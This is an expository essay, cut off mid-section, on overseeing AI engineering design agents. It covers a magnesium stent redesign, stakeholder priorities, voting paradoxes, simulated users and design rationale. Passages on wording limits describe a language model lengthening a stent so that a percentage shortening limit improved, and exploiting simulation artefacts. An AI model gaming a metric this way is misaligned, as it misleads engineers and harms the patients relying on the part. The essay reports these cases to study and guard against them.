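# Human review, inspectable reasoning and stakeholder values in the oversight of AI design agents

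## What AI design agents do and what alignment means for them

Engineering design is the work of turning a need into a description exact enough to build from. Engineers have long used software to draw parts, predict how they will behave and search among variants. An AI design agent is a newer kind of program that operates those tools itself. It proposes a design, runs drawing or simulation software on it, reads the results and revises the design, over many steps. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that is asked to improve the cooling of a turbine blade, and that repeatedly changes the layout of the cooling holes and simulates the airflow. They also judge that industrial use is at an early stage and often follows workflows that people set in advance.

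Alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it, is fairly concrete for design agents. A design agent works towards an objective, a quantity it has been told to maximise or minimise, within limits that every acceptable design must meet whatever its score. A design's stakeholders are the people with a legitimate interest in it, including those who will use it, make it, maintain it, live near it or regulate it. They want a part that serves them, rather than a high score for its own sake, and a design agent is aligned if its finished designs serve them.

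### The design loop

A design agent is built around a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write prose, calculations and computer code. On its own, the model answers a prompt and stops. *Collaborative Agent Reasoning Engineering (CARE)* (2026) defines an agent as a system that repeatedly turns a goal into intermediate decisions and actions. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 230 systems that build things in this way and lists what developers add to the model: planning, memory, tools, observation of results and a way of deciding when to stop. The review includes a system only if at least one observation made along the way changes what the system does next. This excludes programs that write a finished drawing in one go and programs that run a simulation but carry on regardless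 of the result.

The loop starts with a brief, which states what the part is for, what the agent may change, the objective, the limits and the number of simulations the agent may run. The agent proposes a design, often as a short file of numbers, and computer-aided design (CAD) software turns the file into a CAD model, an exact three-dimensional description of the part. Simulation software then tests the design, usually with the finite-element method if the part is solid. In this method, the software divides the shape into thousands of small blocks, called elements, which together form a mesh. It applies the laws of mechanics to every element and its neighbours and solves all the equations together. The output is a map of stress (force per unit of area) and strain (how far the material has stretched or distorted). The agent uses the map to decide what to change and writes the next file.

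Once the brief exists, this loop can run without a person. A process has a human in the loop when a person's decision can stop it or change its course. In the systems that Ren and colleagues describe, engineers correct the agent's assumptions, revise its limits or approve operations it proposes, and the software holds any action that needs authorisation until the approval is recorded. A checkpoint is a point where work stops until someone approves, corrects or rejects it.

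### A stent redesigned in fifteen simulations

In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, to run the whole loop on a magnesium stent, a part that is hard to simulate. A stent is a small tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. The maker cuts it from a thin-walled tube, in this case 16 mm across, leaving rings of zigzag struts joined by links. A balloon inside the vessel then expands the stent, bending the struts at their corners, which are called crowns. Magnesium is attractive because it dissolves in the body over time, but it tolerates less stretching than the alloys used in permanent stents, so the strain in the crowns largely determines whether the stent expands without damage.

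The brief was to reduce strain in the stent's 60 crowns. The objective, Q, is the 90th percentile of the crowns' strains, so only six crowns lie above it. Q was chosen over the single highest strain because that value depends heavily on how the software meshes the part and on the artificial supports that hold the simulated stent in place. The new stent had to open as wide inside as the original, use no more metal, and shorten no more as it expanded, and the exact wording of this last limit turned out to matter. It also had to measure at most 41 mm as cut and follow a set of geometric rules that keep it buildable.

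The agent could set about 1650 values, from the width of all the struts down to small bumps on the edge of a single crown. Each simulation took about two hours, and the budget allowed fifteen, including one for the original design. A classical optimiser that tries the values one after another would exhaust that budget many times over before its first useful step, so engineers normally pick a handful of dimensions for it by hand. The figure of 1650 slightly overstates what the agent handled, because most of its designs gave whole families of crowns the same shape and took only 27 to 40 values to write down. But the agent chose that simplification itself, and making such choices is a good part of an engineer's work.

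Work went in rounds of up to three designs. With each design the agent submitted its reasons and a prediction of the results. The first round shows the loop at its most useful, because the agent tried three separate ideas:

- Longer straight legs between the crowns lowered Q by 15%, but the stent sprang back too far when the balloon was withdrawn and ended up too narrow inside.
- Wider crown tips on shorter legs made matters worse: Q came out at 0.167, where the agent had predicted 0.148.
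- Moving metal from the shoulders of most crowns to their tips, together with a change to the links, lowered Q by 24%, rather more than the agent had predicted.

The agent kept the third idea, made the legs somewhat longer in later rounds, and finished with corrections of a few hundredths of a millimetre. Its thirteenth design met every limit and reduced Q by 32%, from 0.1604 to 0.1085. The calls to the language model cost US$19.44. The run took 35 hours, most of it spent on simulation or waiting for software licences.

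For comparison, Tosca, an industrial program that improves a part by moving the points on its surface in small steps, was given the same fifteen simulations. It lowered Q by 10% within the first three and then stopped improving. According to the paper, Tosca ran with its standard settings, the original stent was already at two of its limits, and an expert with a different set-up might well have done better. Tosca lowered Q by a further 14% when it started from a design that the language model had proposed in a single call. The 10% is therefore a poor measure of what shape optimisers can do beyond this set-up and starting point.

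A second question is whether a lower Q means a better stent outside the simulation that produced it. The two-hour model leaves out crimping (squeezing the stent onto the balloon) and does not track damage to the metal. A colleague of the authors therefore ran one of the agent's earlier designs, about 25% better than the original on Q, through a much fuller model of the deployment that takes 17 to 39 hours per run. Strain in the crowns was 14% lower than in the original, and the most damaged spot carried 63% less damage. But more of the metal passed the point at which tiny pores start to merge (8.6% of the stent, against 7.0% in the original), crimping took about 16% more force, and facing crown tips touched when the stent was fully crimped. The paper reports no such check for the 32% design. GPT-6 Astra worked on the stent only twice, so nobody yet knows how much the result varies from run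 to run.

The researchers exercised judgement before the agent's first design and after its last, but no one intervened while it worked. Beforehand, they wrote the simulation set-up, the objective, the limits and the summary of results that the agent received after each round. They also wrote the scheme of adjustable values, which took the most work and limits what any agent can find. Over a series of pilot sessions, the agent listed changes it could not express in this scheme, and the researchers added some of them. They did not give the agent control of the simulation set-up because, in a side test, a weaker language model had accepted set-ups that ran but measured the wrong thing.

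### The proposal in Intelligent Design 4.0

People gave the stent agent its goal. In *Intelligent Design 4.0*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2025) had looked ahead to agents that might set their own goals. The paper, first posted in June 2025, is a review and framework by five researchers at City University of Hong Kong. It divides the history of AI in engineering design into four stages. The first, in the 1980s and 1990s, relied on hand-written expert rules. The second used machine-learning models trained for one task each, and the third uses large general-purpose models that help with one or a few steps. In the fourth, the "4.0" of the title, teams of agents carry a design from the first request to the finished model.

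The framework assigns an agent to each of five textbook stages: clarifying the task, generating concepts, turning a concept into a system of parts, modelling the parts in detail, and optimising them. The stent agent did only the last two. People had already settled the task, and the layout of rings, crowns and links was fixed. In the full framework, an agent would also clarify the task by extracting goals and constraints from what a user writes or draws. Jiang and colleagues expect that later systems may also fill in vague requests and suggest aims the user had not considered.

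They raise alignment here, asking who is accountable for a goal that a machine formulates and how anyone can ensure that it respects cultural, environmental or organisational norms. They answer in a few lines near the end of the paper, calling for "alignment on two fronts". On the technical side, they want transparent reasoning and validation by a human in the loop. On the social side, they want designers of these systems to build in ethical norms and stakeholders' priorities. They add that policy should keep the agents' actions traceable, define responsibilities and ensure that people can intervene.

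Jiang and colleagues propose these measures but do not test them. They do not say at which of the five stages a person should validate the work, or how a reviewer would tell sound reasoning from reasoning that only reads well. Where priorities such as cost and sustainability conflict, they suggest that agents might bargain, vote or defer to a coordinating agent. The lack of testing is not a serious fault in a paper meant to set out a direction, but each measure rests on an assumption that could be false. The reasons an agent writes down may have had little to do with its choices, a reviewer may miss a fault in a design, and a stakeholder's priority may lose its meaning when it is put into a form that software can act on.

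### Two ways for a design to fail

A design agent can solve the right problem wrongly, or it can solve the wrong problem well. Engineers have long had separate names for the checks against each. According to NASA's *Product Validation*, part of the US space agency's guidance on systems engineering, verification shows that "the product was done right" and validation shows that "the right product was done". Verification compares the product with every written requirement. Validation compares it with what customers and users expect of it in the place where they will use it. A product can pass the first and fail the second, and NASA's main remedy is to work out early, with the stakeholders, how people will operate the thing. (Jiang and colleagues use "validation" more loosely. Someone who checks an agent's calculations against the specification is doing verification in NASA's sense.)

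*EngiAgent* (2026), which concerns agents for open-ended engineering problems, illustrates the first kind of failure with the task of scheduling a community's electricity supply and storage. Typical errors are altering key data, violating physical laws, building an impressive but vague model, and adding too many constraints. In each case the agent was given a sound brief and carried it out badly. The dangerous errors are silent ones, where the design or model still builds, runs and looks plausible. The boundary is a little blurred, since an agent that adds constraints nobody asked for has, strictly speaking, solved a different problem from the one it was set. In practice, a fault belongs to the first kind if a competent person with the brief in hand could find it.

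In the second failure, the brief, or whatever the system uses to measure success, is at fault. Tosca's run on the stent is a clear example. Its target, the peak stress on the surfaces it was free to move, fell by 39%. Meanwhile, strain built up in neighbouring patches that the set-up held fixed and the target did not cover. In the worst spot, strain reached about 2.7 times the highest value in the test data for the metal. Beyond the range of those data, the simulation holds stress constant, so more strain did not increase the calculated stress. The optimiser did very well on its own target, but Q, the number the engineers cared about, did not improve after the third simulation.

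An agent can also fail to match a designer's taste. *TO-Agents* (2026) describes agents that steer topology optimisation towards the look a human designer has asked for. Topology optimisation uses software to determine which parts of a block of material should be solid and which should be empty. In one run on a phone stand, every change the agent made to the settings was mechanically sensible, and the AI model acting as judge approved the result. However, the structure was somewhat disordered and lacked the branching form the designer wanted.

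The stent agent's own work contains a milder case. The design that went through the fuller model took 16% more force to crimp. The people who load stents onto balloons should judge whether that matters, but the brief did not mention crimping, so it set no limit that reflected their needs.

The three measures do not protect equally against the two failures. Inspectable reasoning mainly guards against bad work on the right problem. The reasoning trace, an agent's record of its steps and reasons, may reveal an altered figure or a physics error that is not visible in the finished shape. The stent agent's predictions are useful in the same way, because a reader can compare the predicted 0.148 with the actual 0.167 and see that the idea behind that design was wrong. A trace gives much less protection against work on the wrong problem, because every step can be correct and still lead towards a badly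 chosen objective. It helps there only if the agent has written down what it took the goal to be.

Writing stakeholders' priorities into the task directly addresses the risk that an agent will solve the wrong problem, and does so before it produces any designs. It does not protect against an agent doing the work badly.

The checkpoint has to guard against both kinds of failure, and which one it catches depends on what the reviewer compares the design with. A reviewer with a list of requirements can find the first kind, and one who knows what the users need may find the second. Once the brief is fixed, the checkpoint is also the main remaining defence against a wrong brief, since neither the agent nor the software that scores it checks the brief. Adding a second AI model as judge may not help much, because Wang and colleagues warn that such judges add little independent evidence when they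 share the blind spots of the system they are judging. NASA advises project teams to keep asking, "Are we building the right product for our users and other stakeholders?", and to ask it most diligently in the earliest phases, when a change of direction is still affordable. In the stent run, a reviewer who asked about crimping after the first round would have done so with eleven of the fifteen simulations still to run.

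## Turning stakeholders' priorities into objectives and limits

A better brief for the magnesium stent would have covered crimping force. To write one, someone has to identify the stakeholders, find out what they want, turn those wants into criteria that software can measure, and decide which criteria become limits and which the agent may trade against each other. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, argue that the hard part of deploying AI agents is now this work of "turning social and organizational goals into metrics of success and operational tests", and that success depends on end users and principal stakeholders validating the result. They write about business software and report no trial, but their argument applies fairly directly to engineered parts.

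### Finding the stakeholders and learning what they want

The owner of a cordless vacuum cleaner wants it light, a neighbour wants it quiet, and a repairer wants to reach the battery without breaking the casing. A brief written from customer surveys would probably leave out the neighbour. To guard against this, teams using value sensitive design, a method for building people's values into technology from the outset, list both direct parties, who use the product, and indirect parties, who live with its effects. They then combine three kinds of investigation. Conceptual work identifies which values are at stake and where they might clash, empirical work involves interviewing and observing the people concerned, and technical work examines how particular features help or harm those values. Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts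 with Generative AI*, call the method contested and unevenly adopted, and add that many professional designers do not reflect explicitly on values.

Interviews reveal only some of stakeholders' priorities. *Elicitron* (Ataei, Cheong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct needs, which are obvious to the customer, from latent needs, which people do not put into words and designers often discover late. Professional standards are also hard to put into words. An experienced editor may see at once that a passage is wrong for an encyclopedia without having been able to state the rule in advance.

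In *Editorial Alignment*, Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026) used examples to draw out stakeholders' priorities. They worked with the editors of a Nordic online encyclopedia that was adding an interface built on a language model. In one workshop, the editors discussed how AI might affect their work. Before the other, each editor assessed AI-written text, and the group then compared judgements and wrote an "editorial standard" for the interface's output. No readers took part, so the standard records what the institution wants and doesn't show whether readers are better served. Engineers could similarly give stakeholders sample parts to try. A technician who loads stents might never mention crimping force in an interview, but could well complain about it after trying two samples.

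Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues gave 18 designers 20 minutes to sketch a future AI tool for designers, using generative AI, and asked each to build the concept around one value of their own choosing. In interviews afterwards, the designers were better at spotting harms and mismatches than at saying what it would mean to fulfil the value. The study ended with sketches and interviews, so it shows how designers reason but not whether the values would carry over into a working product. If the pattern holds more widely, limits should be easier to elicit than objectives, because a limit states what must not happen.

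### From wants to criteria

"Light" and "quiet" become criteria once the team has chosen a way to measure them. Quality function deployment uses a table to make that step. The team lists customers' needs down the side, each with an importance rating, and measurable properties of the product across the top. In each cell it enters how strongly the property affects the need, commonly 9 for a strong effect, 3 for moderate, 1 for weak and a blank for none. It then multiplies each entry by the need's importance and adds up the columns. Suppose customers rate lightness 5 and quietness 3. The motor's mass affects lightness strongly and quietness weakly, so its column totals 5 × 9 + 3 × 1 = 48. The casing's thickness affects lightness moderately and quietness strongly, so its column totals 5 × 3 + 3 × 9 = 42.

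These totals look more exact than they are, since the 9, 3 and 1 are conventions. For a design agent, the table may be most useful when an empty row shows that a need has no measure. In a table for the stent, a row for "easy to load onto the balloon" would have had no direct measure among strain, inner width, shortening and metal volume, and someone would have had to add a column or knowingly leave the need out.

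Criteria can become more exact as a design develops. *Decision and Selection*, a chapter of an open textbook on design, points out that nobody can judge early on whether a concept will cost under 15 euros or weigh under 800 grams, though it is often clear that one concept has more parts than another and will probably cost more. It recommends using at most eight to ten criteria to choose among concepts. An agent that already has a CAD model can compute the mass exactly but may still have to guess the cost.

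The team then has to sort the criteria into objectives and limits. A criterion should become a limit if no gain elsewhere could make up for missing it, as with the stress at which the part breaks or a government regulation. Most other criteria are matters of degree, and turning them all into limits can rule out every design.

Another drawback of a limit is that it treats every design within it as equally good. The stent agent's best design ended 0.003 mm inside its limit on inner width, and its metal volume was within 0.3% of the maximum. An optimiser should behave like this, since unused margin does not improve the score, so stakeholders will tend to get designs that barely meet their limits. Starostina and colleagues describe the stent's limits as engineering choices rather than clinical criteria, and the result does not show whether a doctor would have given up a little width for still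 less strain.

### How the wording of a limit can be exploited

A stent gets shorter as the balloon widens it, and engineers can state the shortening in millimetres or as a percentage of the stent's length. While developing the loop, Starostina and colleagues asked the language model for a redesign in a single call, then repeated the call with variations in the prompt. In three of these calls, the prompt made clear that the part was a stent, and two of those three redesigns lengthened it.

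Lengthening the stent counts as progress if shortening is measured as a percentage. The original was 39 mm long and shortened by 1.33 mm, or 3.4%. A 41 mm stent whose ends draw in by the same 1.33 mm shortens by 3.2%. It could even shorten by 1.39 mm, which is worse, and still have a slightly lower percentage than the original. The model may have lengthened the stent for other reasons, without trying to cheat. With a badly written measure, the change improves the score either way, and an agent that reads its scores after every round will keep changes that improve them.

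The researchers therefore ruled out percentages and required every limit to be either an absolute value or the original design's value. The shortening limit became 1.3605 mm, which is the original design's value plus a tolerance of 0.03 mm.

Even with this wording, a design could pass or fail by luck, because the calculated shortening varied by more than the tolerance when the researchers rebuilt and re-meshed practically identical designs. To allow for this variation when comparing methods, they counted a design as breaking the limit only if it shortened by more than 1.5305 mm. They fixed the objective, limits and tolerances before the first call of each run and marked any reading chosen later as such, which kept them from quietly loosening a limit to let in a design they liked.

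Another variation of the prompt shows that the objective can be exploited too. When the researchers removed the physics and gave the model only the numbers, it moved a link away from a crown that was strained largely because of the simulation's artificial supports. The change brought no gain and increased the shortening by 66%. To catch such artefacts, the researchers recalculated the objective without the six crowns next to the supports. They also checked the single most strained crown, because the objective, Q, does not reflect how far the six worst crowns lie above the rest.

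Before a run, a team can check each criterion for ways a design could score better without being any better for the stakeholder whose priority it reflects. For example, a percentage can fall because its denominator grew, or an average can improve while the worst case deteriorates.

### Weights and the Pareto front

The usual way to trade criteria against each other is a weighted sum. The team scores each design from 0 to 1 on every criterion, multiplies each score by a weight that expresses its importance, and adds up the results. Suppose vacuum cleaner A scores 0.9 on lightness and 0.4 on quietness, while B scores 0.6 and 0.8. If lightness has weight *w* and quietness has the remaining 1 − *w*, the totals are:

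- A: 0.9*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) = 0.4 + 0.5*w*
- B: 0.6*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*) = 0.8 − 0.2*w*

A scores higher than B only if 0.7*w* > 0.4, so *w*, the weight on lightness, must be more than 4/7 (about 57%). With equal weights, B scores 0.70 and A scores 0.65.

The figure of 4/7 depends on what scores of 0 and 1 stand for. If the quietness scale runs from 80 decibels (score 0) to 60 decibels (score 1), A is at 72 decibels and B at 64. If the team stretches the scale so that a score of 1 requires 40 decibels, A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.4. A now wins whenever the weight on lightness exceeds 2/5, so with equal weights the winner changes from B to A, even though the machines and weights are the same. A stakeholder who says that lightness and quietness "matter equally" has therefore told the team little. It is safer to ask about actual quantities. If the lightness scale runs from 4 kg to 2 kg, A weighs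 2.2 kg and B 2.8 kg, and the team can ask the owner whether 8 decibels less noise is worth carrying another 600 grams.

*Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering* (Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer, 2013) gives a similar example with three concepts for a production process and four equally weighted criteria. When the team scores each concept from 1 to 5 on each criterion, concept A wins with 14 points to B's 13. If the team instead gives three points to the best concept on each criterion, two to the middle one and one to the worst, B wins by 9 to 8. The ranking reduces A's lead on safety, where A was rated excellent and B inadequate, from four points to two.

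A team that does not trust its weights can put off choosing them. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The designs that no other design dominates form the Pareto front, where improving one criterion means giving something up on another. In *A unified approach to multiple objective design of engineering systems*, Dhingra observes that the criteria for a complex system often conflict and cannot be combined into a single measure, and compares ways of generating designs on the front. Stakeholders can then choose among these designs.

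Weighted sums can also miss part of the front. Imagine a compromise, D, that scores 0.75 on lightness and 0.55 on quietness. Neither A nor B dominates it. But its weighted sum beats A's only if *w* is below 0.5, and beats B's only if *w* is above 0.625, so no weight makes D the winner. An agent told to maximise the sum would discard D every time, even though many buyers might like it best. If the agent were instead given a noise limit of 70 decibels and told to find the lightest machine within it, it would choose D, which weighs 2.5 kg and makes 69 decibels. Repeating the search with different limits traces out the front, but it takes more runs. Those runs are quick when a simulation takes seconds, but not for a part like the stent.

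If the list of criteria is incomplete, the front can leave out designs that a stakeholder would value. A third machine, C, scores 0.3 on lightness and 0.6 on quietness. B is better on both, so C drops out. But if the repairer asked for ease of repair to be a criterion, C could stay on the front by being easier to repair than B.

### When stakeholders disagree

Adding ease of repair brings C back:

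| Design | Lightness | Quietness | Ease of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

If each stakeholder ranks the machines by the one thing he or she cares about, the owner's order is A, B, C, the neighbour's is B, C, A, and the repairer's is C, A, B. When they vote on two machines at a time, A beats B because the owner and the repairer prefer it, B beats C because the owner and the neighbour prefer it, and C beats A because the neighbour and the repairer prefer it. Each machine loses to one of the others, so no machine comes out best. If the group votes on one pair and then puts the winner against the remaining machine, the order of the votes determines the outcome. C wins if the first vote is between A and B, A wins if it is between B and C, and B wins if it is between C and A.

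This bears on the suggestion by Jiang and colleagues that agents representing different priorities might vote. A better voting rule would help only up to a point. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked which procedures can turn individual preferences into a collective ranking, a question that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) calls very basic and whose answer it calls startling. Arrow laid down a few conditions that seem hard to refuse:

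- The procedure accepts any combination of individual rankings and always returns a complete ranking with no circles in it.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of the others.
- No single person's ranking always decides the outcome.

Arrow proved that with three or more options no procedure meets all of them.

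Engineers have disagreed since the 1990s about whether Arrow's theorem limits design. In 1996 George Hazelrigg argued that it does. Jacobs and colleagues quote his claim that quality function deployment is logically inconsistent and "can lead to highly erroneous results", and his view that the satisfaction of customers as a group does not exist. In 1999 Scott and Antonsson replied in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* that the theorem applies only indirectly. They argued that although many people may take part in a design, the decision rests on combining engineering criteria. They added that engineers can say how much better one design is than another, whereas the voters in Arrow's theorem only rank their options.

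They also argued that engineering criteria are well behaved, because for nearly all of them less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better. If the designs can be ordered along a line so that every criterion has one peak and falls away on both sides, majority comparisons cannot form a cycle. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, shows that such criteria do not always allow such an ordering. He takes four alternatives of increasing power, *a* to *d*, and ranks them by weight (*a, b, c, d*), by power-to-weight ratio (*c, b, d, a*) and by cost (*d, a, b, c*). For each criterion, either less is better or more is better, yet by majority *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *d*, and *d* beats *a*.

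In 2005, Maarten Franssen went further than Hazelrigg. He held that combining criteria and combining voters' preferences are problems with the same structure, so Arrow's theorem applies even to an engineer working alone. Gaertner notes, as Franssen did, that voters normally count equally while criteria seldom do, but thinks Arrow's framework can accommodate this difference.

The disagreement is about whether anyone can compare degrees of preference. Adding up the rows of the table gives A 1.8, C 1.7 and B 1.6, a ranking with no circle. But adding them means treating a tenth of a point on the owner's scale as worth the same as a tenth on the repairer's. When one buyer weighs grams against decibels, the team can ask the buyer how many grams a decibel is worth, and Scott and Antonsson's position is well founded. No measurement gives such an exchange rate between the owner and the neighbour,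 so somebody has to decide how much the owner's tired arm counts against the neighbour's quiet evening.

*Impossible by design?* (McComb, Goucher-Lambert and Cagan, 2017) takes a middle position along these lines. It argues that the theorem applies early in a project, when people disagree about what the criteria are and how much they matter, but no longer applies once the team has agreed on them. This seems about right, though agreement within a design team may leave out the neighbour.

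Hazelrigg's conclusion is also stronger than the theorem allows. Arrow showed that every procedure fails for some set of rankings, but not how often a given procedure fails in practice. Dym, Wood and Scott (2002), in *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, defend the common practice of comparing designs in pairs and counting the wins. They show that it gives the same result as the Borda count, in which a design earns more points the higher each person ranks it. The Borda count breaks the condition that the ranking of two designs should not depend on the other options, but they doubt that this causes severe problems in practice.

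McComb and colleagues tried to measure how often five voting rules meet Arrow's conditions. They had 51 students handle and rate ceramic drinking mugs, and discarded 15 who gave clearly different ratings to two identical mugs. They used the remaining ratings to build a statistical model of preferences, then simulated thousands of groups of three to 15 people ranking three to six mugs. The best rule was Copeland's, in which a design gains a point for every head-to-head vote it wins and loses one for every defeat. The Borda count met the conditions in about 40% of cases, and the other three rules, including plurality voting, did so in less than 5%. Copeland's rule was also hard to manipulate. In over 95% of cases, nobody could have got a better result by misstating their preferences.

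When the rankings were random, even Copeland's rule and the Borda count met the conditions only a little more than a tenth of the time. Students at one university probably agree about mugs more than owners, neighbours and repairers agree about vacuum cleaners, so groups with opposed interests may well fall nearer to the random case. The simulations tested only the consistency of the rules, and nobody checked whether people liked the winning mugs. For a design agent, this suggests that the brief should name the rule in advance, and that if the votes form a cycle, the software should report this to a person instead of breaking the tie according to which pair it compared first.

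### Simulated users

Consulting real stakeholders takes time, but language models can simulate them in minutes. Jiang and colleagues' framework includes an "Empathy Agent" that would infer what users intend and feel so that the other agents can take it into account. Ataei and colleagues, at the software company Autodesk, built a similar system called Elicitron. It used GPT-4 Turbo to invent users of a tent, describe each user's experience of putting it up and packing it away, and answer interview questions as that user. One invented camper with arthritis could not grip the small zip and asked for twist-in stakes that need no hammer.

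Ataei and colleagues created three sets of 20 users and had two raters count the latent needs in the answers. The average was 8.8 per user when the model chose the users freely, 9.9 when a prompt steered it away from typical campers, and 10.9 when the researchers wrote the list of unusual users. All three averages were higher than the average from an earlier study based on interviews with 20 people, but that study reported no measure of spread, so the researchers could not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

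A deeper weakness of the comparison is that the people in the earlier study were ordinary users simulating unusual conditions, for instance with a blindfold for poor sight or oven mittens for stiff hands. One simulation was therefore outscoring another, and a language model that writes at length has an obvious advantage when raters count ideas. Campers with arthritis or poor sight were not asked in any of Elicitron's three experiments whether they recognised the needs as their own. *NeuroDivSim* (2026) reviews criticism of simulating disabilities in this way, including findings that designers can mistake a temporary approximation for lived experience and may come away with a lower opinion of what disabled people can do. Its own tool uses a language model to set out assumptions about a user so that designers can inspect and edit them, and does not treat the output as testimony.

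The list of users also depends on the prompting method. When Elicitron generated all its users in one prompt, they included soldiers, aid workers and field researchers, but this whole group was missing when it generated each user in a separate prompt. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites evidence that assigning a model a persona can amplify stereotypes, and *PersonaCite* (2026) cites studies in which models flattened the differences within identity groups. Both effects would hide the unusual needs that a team consults more people to find.

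*What Would GPT Click* (2026) compared synthetic participants with human ones in click tests of an interface. Wrong answers that large groups of people chose were missing from the synthetic data or appeared only as outliers. When labels and tasks were clearly related in meaning, the model predicted what the designer intended better than it predicted what users did. This is a serious fault in a stand-in for users, because the tests are meant to show where people misunderstand the design.

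Even if simulated users matched people's answers, that would not be enough for testing changes to a design. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that experiments on simulated users can be confounded, meaning that something else changes along with what the experimenter meant to vary. For example, if a prompt raises the price of the tent, the model may also simulate a richer camper.

*Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) reports a more hopeful view from Anthis and colleagues, that language models could simulate a range of user studies if researchers overcome five main challenges. Narrow uses of simulated users are also easier to check than broad ones. *ReqElicitGym* (2026), for example, uses a simulated user to test how well AI systems conduct interviews. This user is allowed to reveal only needs that people have already written down, and the developers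 compared its behaviour with 33 interview sessions with real users. For a team writing a brief, simulated users look useful for drafting questions and suggesting kinds of stakeholder nobody had thought of, but each need they produce remains a guess until someone who would have that need confirms it.

### Revising the brief during the design

Enni and colleagues dispute what the four steps suggest, that priorities exist before the design does and only need collecting. They criticise the common practice of gathering many people's preferences and averaging them, because it reduces people to sources of data with little say in how their answers are used. They want participants to negotiate the standard, contest it and change it as the system and their own work develop, and the encyclopedia editors' standard is meant to be a living document. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reach a similar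 view in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers, and define value alignment as "an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents". The review summarises what researchers have written and does not test whether continued negotiation produces better systems. It also left out papers that its database filed under engineering but not computer science, so it applies only indirectly to physical products.

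Engineering examples give some reason to agree with them. The owner of the vacuum cleaner may not know how much 600 grams matters until they have two machines to lift, and nobody had reason to discuss crimping force until a redesigned stent needed more of it. But Starostina and colleagues had a good reason to fix the brief before each run, since people who can change the objective after seeing the results can make almost any design count as a success.

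The two demands are compatible if changes happen between runs. The stent researchers already extended the adjustable values only between sessions. A team could treat objectives, weights and limits the same way, keep a dated record of who asked for each change, and have a person approve the new version before the next run starts. Software can rescore old designs with new weights in seconds, but a limit on crimping force would take more work because the researchers would first have to add crimping to the simulation.

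## Recording reasoning that a reviewer can check

A dated record of the brief shows what people asked a design agent to do. A reviewer also needs to know why the agent chose one shape over another. Engineers call a record of the reasons for a design, including the options its designers rejected, a design rationale, and they struggled to leave each other such records long before AI.

### Design rationale before AI

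*Making Argumentation Serve Design* (1996) credits Horst Rittel, who taught design and architecture, with first calling for systematic records of this kind. In *Issues as Elements of Information Systems*, Kunz and Rittel (1970) proposed the issue-based information system (IBIS) for political planning. Their abstract, reproduced in CogNexus Institute's *Horst Rittel's Legacy*, mentions three manual versions that government agencies were trying out.

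*Issue-Based Information Systems for Design* (1988) describes a system in which each issue has several alternative positions, and arguments support or oppose a position or another argument. Discussion raises new issues, which people treat in the same way. For a cordless vacuum cleaner, one issue might be where to put the battery, with the handle and the floor end as two positions. The owner objects that a battery in the handle tires the wrist, and the repairer objects that dirt gets into the floor end. The second objection raises a new issue, how to seal the casing. The record keeps everyone's objections, including those that were overruled.

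A later notation, questions, options and criteria (QOC), adds the standards by which the team compares the answers. Under the question about the battery, the team would list the two options and assess each against criteria such as weight on the wrist and time to replace the battery. A reader can see at once if the team never assessed one of the options for ease of repair. QOC's developers intended teams to build the analysis alongside the product, not as a history of the project. The effort should prove worthwhile when somebody has to change the design later, but the developers described that benefit as a goal they had yet to reach.

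Parnas and Clements (1986), in *A rational design process: How and why to fake it*, went furthest in separating the record of a design from its history. They argued that nobody will succeed in deriving a real program step by step from an exact statement of requirements, but that a team can and should document the program as if it had been derived that way. The practice is defensible because an engineer who inherits the program needs the argument for its present form, and a history of the false starts would mostly get in the way.

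An AI agent's false starts show a reviewer which options the agent tried and how often its expectations failed. A document that presents the design as if it were deduced without mistakes hides both. Agents therefore probably need two records, a tidy rationale for whoever maintains the design and an unedited history for whoever checks it.

### Who pays for the record

*Making Argumentation Serve Design* gives two reasons why designers cannot, and should not, write down all their reasoning. Recording everything would take too much effort away from designing, and many of the issues are trivial to a competent designer. Designers also make some decisions without conscious thought as they build, so they have to reconstruct those reasons afterwards. Incentives are a problem too, because the designer does the writing and somebody else, perhaps years later, gets most of the benefit.

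An agent that uses a language model can attach an essay to each of thirteen designs for a few cents apiece, but a reviewer then has to read them all. The essays are also weaker evidence of thought than a human designer's notes. Notes that took effort to write suggested that somebody had thought about the choice, whereas a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any choice after making it. It takes experiments to find out whether the stated reasons drove the choice. Without experiments, a reviewer can still compare the record's statements with something outside the text, and the forms a record can take differ mainly in how much a reviewer can compare in this way.

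### Free text

Language models record their reasoning as free text by default. A reviewer can check whether the text is consistent with itself and with the brief, for example by redoing the arithmetic, looking for contradictory steps, and confirming that the agent quotes the brief's limits correctly. Checking anything further requires an expert who can redo the reasoning, and the text rarely shows which sentences to doubt.

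Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *DesignerlyLoop*, interviewed eight designers and watched three of them develop a concept with OpenAI's GPT-4 for half an hour each. These three spent 40–60% of the session on follow-up questions to work out why the model had suggested a material or what it had assumed. The answers came as continuous narratives, so the designers could not find the step where the model had departed from their intentions and had to accept or reject the whole answer. Three people are too few to trust the percentages, but the complaint is plausible.

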